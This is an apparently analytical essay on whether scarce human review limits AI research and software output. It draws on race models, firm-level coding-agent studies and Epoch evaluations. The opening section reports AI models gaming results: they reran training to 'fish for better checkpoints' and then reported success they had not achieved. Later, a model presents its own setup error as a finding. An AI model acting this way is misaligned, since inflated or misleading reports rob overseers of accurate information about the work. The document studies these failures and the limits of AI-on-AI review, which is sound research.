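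Agents can also produce a good score without a good method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for how much Sol's technique slowed training, it achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none. Yet both models reported success, and researchers had to check every claim. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until a lucky one looked better, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

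Chance alone can produce impressive scores when it is easy to try again. If the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 points too high, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A machine can correct this by running the chosen method again with new random numbers, since the luck won't repeat. People still have to anticipate the problem and require the rerun, but they do so once for a whole class of experiments, which takes much less human oversight than reading each result.

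In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects such problems to undermine the whole project of AI that improves itself inside a data centre. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. He argues that an isolated AI that trained against benchmarks would seem to approach superintelligence while learning skills that fail outside the lab. For most jobs, the records it would need to practise on don't exist until AI systems do those jobs.

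Reed makes an exception for coding, where the text is the task itself. His argument therefore doesn't apply to much of AI research, only to what that research can achieve in other fields. More reviewers would not help there, because they don't have the missing records. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also lie outside the lab. Both accounts could be right about AI's effects on the economy even if limited oversight did not slow AI research at all.

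### Work that needs judgement

Some research has no score, and the best recent evidence about it comes from Epoch AI, which graded models on tasks from its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch counts anything below 100% as a failure, because a person then has to find and correct the mistakes.

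The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The numbers were real, and no automatic check on them would have exposed the mistake. To catch it, someone had to understand the experiment well enough to see that the setup had caused the failures.

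Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a weakness in a system that might replace a human reviewer.

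Epoch's tasks come from one research group that doesn't build frontier models, and the best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task before the October results, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. So the study supports a claim about late 2026 but provides little evidence about how long human judgement will be needed.

Anthropic has tested a judgement closer to its own research, the choice of what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about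 20% of the time. Models can often improve on people's mistakes, but a lab that always followed them would lose many good decisions, and it can't know in advance which of its researchers' choices are mistakes.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are also getting better at work that is hard to score. They warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. As agents take on longer and vaguer projects, reliable scores may therefore become scarcer just as people depend on them more.

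The case for an automatic limit is therefore weak for writing and optimising code, making training more efficient and lowering pretraining loss, the activities that most directly speed up AI development. It is stronger for choosing problems, designing measures, deciding whether a small-scale result will hold at full scale and explaining unexpected results. It is also strong for judging whether a new model behaves as its developers intend, which no single number can measure. Anthropic's agents could make rapid progress on a safety problem because people had first defined a score for it. Where nobody can do that, a shortage of human review may slow safety work more than capabilities work.

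## When does it pay a competing lab to use unchecked work?

A lab can use much of what its AI systems produce without anyone reading it first. Whether it gains from this depends on how much money and time review takes, including time in the queue, and on how much the missed faults would harm the lab itself.

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains a fault that a reviewer would catch, *L* the lab's own loss if that fault gets through, *c* the cost of the review and *d* the cost of waiting for it. A lab that cares only about its own results gains by skipping review when

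p × L < c + d

Suppose *p* is 2% and *L* is $1 million, so a review prevents an expected loss of $20,000. If the reviewer's time costs $2,000 and the wait costs $5,000, the review costs less than the loss it prevents, and the lab should do it. Now suppose a close rival raises the cost of waiting to $50,000, because customers who leave for a better model may not come back. The review now costs $52,000, and the lab should skip it, although faults are as common and as harmful as before.

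Other changes can tip the decision too. The table starts from the case without a rival and alters one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected loss that review prevents | Cost of review and waiting | Cheaper for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $7,000 | Review |
| A close rival raises the cost of waiting to $50,000 | $20,000 | $52,000 | Skip |
| The queue grows from one day to ten, at $5,000 a day | $20,000 | $52,000 | Skip |
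| Better agents cut the chance of a fault to 0.5% | $5,000 | $7,000 | Skip |
| A tired reviewer catches only a quarter of the faults | $5,000 | $7,000 | Skip |
| The work goes into a training run, and a fault would cost $100 million | $2 million | $7,000 | Review |

A shortage of reviewers lengthens the queue, which raises *d* and gives the lab more reason to skip review. But a lab that followed the rule would still review its biggest commitments, such as changes to a very expensive training run, even with a close rival.

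Lermen gives a reason to expect reviewers to tire. People who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking once the first few rounds have gone well. Their reviews then catch less, so the lab loses less by dropping them.

Both costs on the right-hand side of the rule appear in older work on AI competition. In the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures pay for them and develop more slowly than teams that ignore them.

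### Costs that the lab does not count

Suppose the fault would also cost outsiders $100 million. The expected loss to everyone is then 2% of $101 million, or $2.02 million, so the $52,000 review is worth its cost to society as a whole. The lab's own expected loss is still $20,000, so it still skips the review. Economists call the outsiders' loss an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. In this example, the lab would pay for the review if it had to bear more than 1.6% of the outside harm, which is why some proposals rely on liability.

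Better agents don't remove the problem. If the chance of a fault fell to 0.1%, the lab's expected loss would be only $1,000, and it would skip review even without a rival. The expected loss to outsiders would still be $100,000, almost twice the cost of review and waiting.

The lab also overstates what waiting costs society. When a delay costs a lab $50,000 because customers move to a rival, the rival gains most of what the lab loses. If the rival gains $45,000, the cost to society is only $7,000, made up of $5,000 for the delay and $2,000 for the review. The review would then be worthwhile for society even if no outsider were at risk.

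Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for both distortions. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The labs choose their speed rather than how much to review, but waiting for review is one way to go slower. A lab acting alone accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (for small values, roughly the probability of catastrophe) by 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that binds all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

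Of those 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.25 from impatience for profit. The racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, while under a common rule it would take 69 months.

The contest's share depends partly on how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match. The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If it is 25% instead, the contest explains on average 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, rather than 65%. The direction of both distortions is more certain than their size.

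### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

The rule takes the cost of review as given. Catalini and colleagues try to explain why that cost would stay high while the cost of producing work collapses. They rank all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here *i* is the task's place in the ranking, *K* is the available computing power and knowledge, *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before an error would show, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler finds some coding errors within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent. The cost in the model covers that whole period because whoever approves the work is responsible for it throughout. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee a problem.

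At a wage of $100 an hour and an experience level of 5, verifying a task costs $200 if its errors take 10 hours to surface and $20,000 if they take 1,000 hours. Ten times more computing power would cut the cost of automation by 90% but leave both verification costs unchanged.

A firm gives a task to AI when the cost to automate is below the wage. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two thresholds sort work into four zones. The percentages below are invented to show how the zones relate.

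| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for AI to do | Safe industrial zone (40% of tasks) | Runaway risk zone (30%) |
| Cheaper for a person to do | Human artisan zone (10%) | Pure tacit zone (20%) |

In an AI lab, speeding up code that must still pass good tests would fall in the safe industrial zone. A training change that subtly alters a model's behaviour, in ways that show up only in its successors, would fall in the runaway risk zone.

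The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Here it is 70% minus 50%, or 20 points. The runaway risk zone is larger than the gap because a tenth of all tasks are easy to check but not yet worth automating. As computing power grows, every task eventually moves into the top row. If people's ability to check stayed the same, half of all work would then be in the safe industrial zone and half in the runaway risk zone.

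Catalini and colleagues expect people's ability to check work to decline as AI takes over the routine work through which people become experts. In their model, halving the time people spend on routine work and practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost to verify. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps AI take over their tasks. Better experts may not make checks cheaper, because an expert who works four times as fast for eight times the wage costs twice as much per check.

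Some unverified work departs from what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage the "Trojan Horse" externality, because such work passes its tests and meets its targets long before anyone notices the fault. Its size is

damage = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × A

*A* is the amount of AI work, *v* is the share of it that people verify, and *τ* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the AI's work matches human intentions. In the illustration, people can check 40 of every 70 tasks that AI does, so *v* is about 57%. If *τ* is 0.9, about 4.3% of AI work does hidden damage. That share rises to 5% once AI does every task. If *A* has grown tenfold by then, the total damage has grown almost twelvefold.

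These results depend on several assumptions. The core model takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. In the model, more computing power always makes automation cheaper, so AI ends up doing everything by construction. Checking becomes cheaper only if experts gain experience, their wages fall or errors surface sooner. Better monitoring tools could make errors surface sooner, and if AI research improved those tools as quickly as it increased output, the runaway risk zone would not have to grow.

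The argument that firms will choose to skip checks is incomplete. Catalini and colleagues have a firm pick the verification budget that minimises the cost of checking plus the part of the Trojan Horse damage that it has to pay for, through lawsuits, insurance or a lost reputation. If it pays for none, its budget collapses. But their formula for the firm's profit also includes revenue from verified output, which rises as the firm checks more, and they leave that revenue out when they work out the budget. With it included, a firm would do some checking even if nobody could sue it. Their conclusion is strongest where buyers can't tell unverified work from verified work and so pay the same for both.

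An AI lab is the first to use its own research, so it has good reason to find out whether a training method works. It has much less reason to look for a flaw in the finished model that would mainly hurt others.

### AI that checks AI

A firm can also replace the human reviewer with a second AI system. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of such a check falls towards zero as computing power grows, so more tasks appear affordable to verify. They warn that these checks may give false confidence, since a checker built like the system it checks is likely to make the same mistakes.

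A lab that follows the rule for skipping review could drop a human review that is worth more than it costs, if it overestimates its AI reviewer. Suppose that 2% of AI-made changes contain a fault and the lab believes its AI reviewer catches 90% of the faults. Then 0.2% of changes would still contain one, and an additional human review would prevent an expected loss of $2,000. The review costs $7,000 even without a close rival, so the lab drops it. But suppose the AI reviewer can't recognise half of the faults, because it would have made them itself, and catches 90% of the rest. Then 1.1% of changes still contain a fault, and the human review was worth $11,000. The lab's records of caught faults wouldn't reveal the mistake.

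How much this matters depends on how strongly the two systems' errors are correlated. Catalini and colleagues assume a strong correlation but don't measure it. A reviewer based on a different model would probably share fewer blind spots, and a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgement might share none.

### What happens when every team reasons this way

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success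 is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

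s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

*μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the five teams disliked each other half as much (*e* = 0.5), the chance would be 20%. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the same values of *μ* and *e*, for teams that know more.

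| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

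More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, but if skill matters much more (*μ* = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team seldom beats four others. In Gan's main calculation, which divides a fixed total danger among the labs, extra labs raise the pace sharply. Labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

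*Racing to the Precipice* describes a single race that ends with the first powerful AI. Today's labs release one model after another, so a lab that gets a reputation for bad models can lose the next round. In the paper's 2013 model, every cut in precautions also makes a team faster, which is doubtful when the precaution is reviewing work.

### Why a racing lab might still check some work

A lab that skips too many checks loses time to its own errors. The decision rule includes this delay in *L* and suggests that a racing lab would check selected parts of its work.

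Suppose that 100 changes are waiting, that each review costs $52,000 because a rival is close, and that on average two of the changes contain a fault that would cost $1 million. Reviewing everything costs $5.2 million, and reviewing nothing costs $2 million in faults. A cheap automatic screen might pick out ten changes with an 11% chance of a fault each, leaving 90 with a 1% chance. Reviewing only those ten costs $520,000 and lets through faults that would cost $900,000 on average, for a total of $1.42 million. In a race between labs with these costs, a lab that reviews only the ten flagged changes does better than one that reviews all 100 or none.

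Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to replace exhaustive auditing with sampling and automated tests. If they are right, scarce review would delay the riskiest tenth of the work, while the rest would proceed at machine speed.

However, the lab chooses its sample to limit its own losses. If each fault would also cost outsiders $100 million, the expected harm to them from the 90 unread changes is $90 million, while reading those changes would cost $4.7 million.

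A lab also has less reason to review work when faults surface late. Suppose a fault shows up only after the lab has replaced the model, or nobody can trace it to its source, so the lab expects to bear just 30% of the loss. Review then saves the lab $6,000 instead of $20,000, and skipping it is profitable even without a rival.

A lab with a long lead also has less reason to skip checks, because it loses little by waiting. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 or more gives total safety.

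In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is great enough, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

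The risk needed to make holding back worthwhile depends on how much the firms give up by doing so. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year while they race, and safety advances at half their top speed. Holding back to the pace of safety would then lower their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it is better than racing only if the effective risk of disaster is above 5% a year. At low risk the firms race. At intermediate risk they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, holding back is the only equilibrium.

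This is the best theoretical argument that competing firms could slow down without a rule. It applies only if a disaster would ruin the firms themselves, so it doesn't cover a fault that mostly harms outsiders.

A lead reassures only the lab that has it, and in the restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, the firm that is behind always races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices came from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum, not just from a taste for risk. A company's managers might weigh a real disaster differently from participants in a game, but they would also have more money at stake.

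### Restraint that rivals cannot see

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse that situation in *Racing to Ruin*. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until a disaster happens, and the same can happen if each doubts that the other is rational. Finding out faster doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

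When firms can watch each other and react, one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to point the other way, since more knowledge made its races more dangerous. But its teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so a team that learns a rival is close can only take more risk.

Without that response, restraint achieves little. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three slowed down.

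Rivals can see when a lab launches a model, but not whether anyone read the code behind it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can pause, hidden work makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can react. A skipped code review may never become visible. A lab that waits for its reviewers therefore can't tell whether its rivals are waiting too, and they have no reason to slow down in response to a decision they can't see.

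## Did human review hold back software firms that adopted AI coding agents?

Software firms already face a version of the labs' problem, because coding agents write more code than engineers can comfortably read. In the two largest studies, a big rise in code led to a much smaller rise in finished software. One team tracked the extra code through review and found that approval took 56% longer. Human review probably held these firms back, but other steps did too, and the firms had less to gain from skipping review than an AI lab racing its competitors.

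Both studies compare firms or developers that had adopted agents by choice with others that had not. A randomized experiment would be more convincing, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) considers the data from its latest attempt unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. These refusals probably lowered the measured gain. METR also couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

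### Inside 655 firms

The Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records link code on GitHub to issues in Jira, where firms track tasks and bugs, so the economists can follow work from the first draft until it goes live, when the firm marks the issue as resolved.

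Because firms adopted agents at different times, early adopters can be compared with firms that had not yet adopted them. For example, if code output rose 25% over the summer at a firm that adopted agents in March, and 5% at a firm that adopted them in September, the estimated effect of agents would be 20 percentage points. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if output at the two firms would have grown at the same rate without agents. Chen and Stratton think it would have, because the security checks, legal approval and pilots that come before a purchase take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. The estimate would be misleading if early adopters also changed something else when they adopted agents, such as their approval rules.

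In the November 2026 version of their paper, Chen and Stratton follow 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from the start of 2021 until August 2026, using 445 million recorded events. They count a whole firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use agents, so the effect on a heavy user is probably larger than the average they report. The software writer Woodruff (2026) gives the paper's main estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

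| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Issues resolved | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
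| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Pull requests grew 2.6 times as much as finished work. The rise in resolved issues was borderline, meaning the data barely distinguish it from no rise. The previous generation of tools, which suggested code as a person typed, had essentially no effect on resolved issues.

The labour figures give a rough idea of how carefully people read the extra code. If the total time for coding and review stayed the same, review took about 34% of it before agents arrived and 49% afterwards. Review labour also grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much time on each line as before. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, reviewers let more drafts through unread as the queue grows, but these firms moved people into review instead. Woodruff had written earlier that week that most teams respond to a surge of code by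 rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

A firm can't easily clear the review queue by hiring. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so capacity depends on how many engineers understand each part of the system. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the engineer's project, and that colleague looked at them about once a week.

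A review queue can lengthen because more drafts arrive or because the drafts are worse. Pipeline Mag's coverage of the August version of the paper points to worse drafts, since reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request although the pull requests were no bigger. If poor drafts cause much of the delay, better agents would shorten the queue and ease the limit, even if firms kept human review.

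Chen and Stratton's estimates also changed between versions. In August, with data up to March 2026, they found 30% more lines of code but no significant rise in resolved issues, and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. In November, they estimated that resolved issues rose 13.7%. The sample shrank from 718 firms to 655 between the two versions, so they are not strictly comparable, but newer agents may have turned more of their code into resolved issues. In the August version, Chen and Stratton also tested whether firms were resolving bigger issues, which a count would miss. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

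### Output in 2031

Chen and Stratton end the November version with a five-year simulation. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These increases equal annual growth of about 10% and 35%.

Slow review would leave these firms with 64% less output in 2031 than they could otherwise have, even without a law requiring them to wait. The CES formula produces the levelling off when extra code can't replace human effort. This gives some support to the view that limited oversight slows AI progress by itself.

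The gap between the slow and fast paths is also what a firm could gain by dropping review. A firm whose yearly software output is worth $10 million today would have output worth $15.8 million by 2031 on the slow path and $44.1 million on the fast one. If it could reach the fast path by dropping review, it would gain unless the resulting faults cost it more than $28 million a year. This assumes that prices hold, which they would not if every firm's output quadrupled. But in the rule for when a lab gains by skipping review, this gain counts as part of the cost of waiting, and it keeps growing after the slow path has levelled off.

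The simulation makes review faster but doesn't remove it. Woodruff points out that a firm could speed up review honestly, with smaller changes and better tests that help a person understand new code faster. Or it could raise the threshold for automatic approval and let one model approve another's work. Time to approval falls in both cases, and managers may need months to find out which one happened at their firm. Woodruff sees the bottleneck as a safeguard that works under heavy load, and worries that people will use the 341.4% figure to argue for removing it.

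Chen and Stratton's two paths are also extremes. Review is unlikely to stay at its 2026 pace for five years while AI reviewers improve, but it may not keep up with coding.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues, who estimated the elasticity *s* at 0.25, studied more than 100,000 individual developers instead of firms. They combined the developers' public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool.

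Demirer and colleagues' main difficulty was finding a fair comparison. Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so the comparison group had to be busy too. And by 2025, people who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They measured each developer's output relative to that person's average over the previous 11 weeks, and estimated the effect over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

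The paper also applied the test to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits. So perhaps 23 points of the 109% rise that followed the adoption of supervised agents reflect a busy spell rather than the agent.

The table shows the effects by stage. Supervised agents work alongside the developer in real time, while autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

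| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The widely quoted figures of 180%, 50% and 30% come from the last column, which adds up the other three. No single group of developers showed a 180% rise in commits. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of autocomplete from people who subscribed in 2022 and the effects of agents from people who adopted them in 2025. The total for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves.

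The elasticity is estimated from how the gains shrink from stage to stage. In the model, if *s* were 1 and every stage depended equally on the one before, the logarithm of the growth factor would shrink by the same proportion at each stage. If *s* is below 1, the first human stage absorbs most of the gain and later stages absorb less. The autocomplete figures roughly follow the second pattern. The logarithm falls from 1.19 for lines of code to 0.41 for files, which is 35% of its previous value. Over the four steps from files to releases, each step retains about 70% on average. Demirer and colleagues found that this shrinkage fits an elasticity of 0.25.

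Most of the shrinkage happens before any colleague is asked to approve a pull request. With supervised agents, lines of code rise 741% but pull requests rise only 65%. Some of that gap comes from review in a broad sense, because developers read the agent's code before committing it. Some may be an illusion, since agents write wordier code, a possibility Demirer and colleagues raise. Approval by a second person can account only for the later drop, from 65% more pull requests to 26% more projects and 20% more releases. The elasticity of 0.25 therefore measures how much software depends on human effort of every kind, and doesn't measure the effect of review separately.

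The figure for releases is also the least certain. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude people with no releases in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of the 17,346 people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Releases rose by 29% in that group. Among users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex, the rise was about 1% or less and could easily have been zero.

The averages reflect occasional contributors more than full-time engineers. Each developer's percentage change counts equally, and the least active quarter, who averaged fewer than one commit a week, increased their commits by 217% with supervised agents, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Professional engineers at a lab presumably resemble the most active group, so they would have less extra code to get through the later stages than the averages suggest. However, the data stop in March 2026,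 and the gains may have grown since. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still.

### Other things that slow a release

Longer approval times show that code waited for reviewers, but they don't prove that the wait delayed releases, since other steps may have caused the same delay.

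In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, Mert Demirer says that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI does badly and people have to finish. He and his co-authors mention testing, polishing and the search for something that users want. The technology publisher O'Reilly adds product decisions, legal compliance and the release process itself. It cites data from CircleCI on 28 million automated build and test runs. Activity was intense on the side branches where engineers try things out, but flat or falling on the main branch from which firms ship. A shortage of reviewers would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of anything else a change needs before it can merge.

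Customers may also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, had broadly increased since mid-2025. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra applications were poor or people take time to discover new ones. More reviewers would not speed up discovery and might not improve the applications. An AI lab does not face this limit with its research code, because it uses the code itself.

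Some of the human work comes after review. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey in which debugging, understanding and maintaining code had become the main bottleneck. Undo, which sells tools for tracing the causes of faults, paid for the survey, so it had an interest in that result. If the result is right, a firm that dropped review would still be limited by human work later, when someone has to repair code that nobody understands.

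### From software firms to AI labs

Woodruff has two reservations about the Harvard results. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, and bug reports are a poor measure of outages, on which the paper has no data. Bug reports also arrive late, and agents did not write some of the code in the sample until the summer of 2026, so that code had at most a few months to fail before the data ended.

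Evidence from open-source projects gives some support to the first reservation. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the opposite of what happened in the firms. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend and not to agents. Developers in those comparison repositories may have used AI without leaving a trace, however, so AI could still be behind the trend. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier because of this problem. Awan also found that developers who worked with agents tested somewhat more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer, so they had not simply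 become careless.

The firms' own rules caused part of the delay that the automatic-limit view attributes to scarcity. The junior engineer's code waited because only one person had permission to approve it. Another engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-written code after such code caused outages. No government made these firms wait, and the second company tightened its rule because it had suffered the damage itself, which is how the automatic limit should work. But the limit depends on a firm's own faults hurting it soon enough and clearly enough to make it change its rules. A lab may get no such warning when its unreviewed work makes a later model less trustworthy.

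Chen and Stratton compared firms with and without agents but didn't isolate the effect of review. Their results therefore can't show what would have happened to a firm that merged all its agents' code without reading it, and the two views disagree about whether a firm would benefit from doing that. The number of bug reports stayed stable, which suggests that reviewers caught many of the extra faults, but we can't estimate from it how much damage they prevented.

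Most of these firms face weaker competition than frontier labs do. A maker of accounting software that ships a feature two weeks late may lose a few sales. In Gan's model, racing labs refuse to wait mainly because they are competing for leadership. The software firms' willingness to wait when a delay does little harm therefore doesn't show how labs would behave when a delay could lose them the lead.

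Research code also needs fewer approvals than product code. An engineer needs a merged pull request to ship a feature, while a researcher can run an experiment from an unmerged branch, read the score and plan the next one. The queue that Chen and Stratton measured would not delay that work, but it would still apply to the shared code that a lab's training runs and products depend on. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as the bottlenecks for her team, according to O'Reilly.

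Code output also rose much more at Anthropic, about eightfold per person, compared with 44% in the firms. If Anthropic's engineers once spent 34% of their coding and review time on review, as the firms did, then reading eight times as much code at the old pace would take 2.7 times the hours they used to spend on both. Even if they stopped writing code by hand and spent all their old coding and review hours on review, they could read only 2.9 times as much code as before. The eightfold figure probably includes some padding, but it's hard to see how people could have read that much code as carefully as the firms' reviewers did.

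## Do organisations drop or automate checks that slow them down?

The firms in the Harvard study mostly kept human review, even as it became slower and stricter. Other organisations have looked for ways to shorten the queue of work awaiting review. When more work arrives than people can check, an organisation can limit incoming work, automate the check, or accept work unchecked. The clearest cases of limiting incoming work in 2026 come from maintainers of free software, many of them volunteers. Companies that gain from their own agents' output have more often automated the check, and at least two teams no longer require anyone to read their code.

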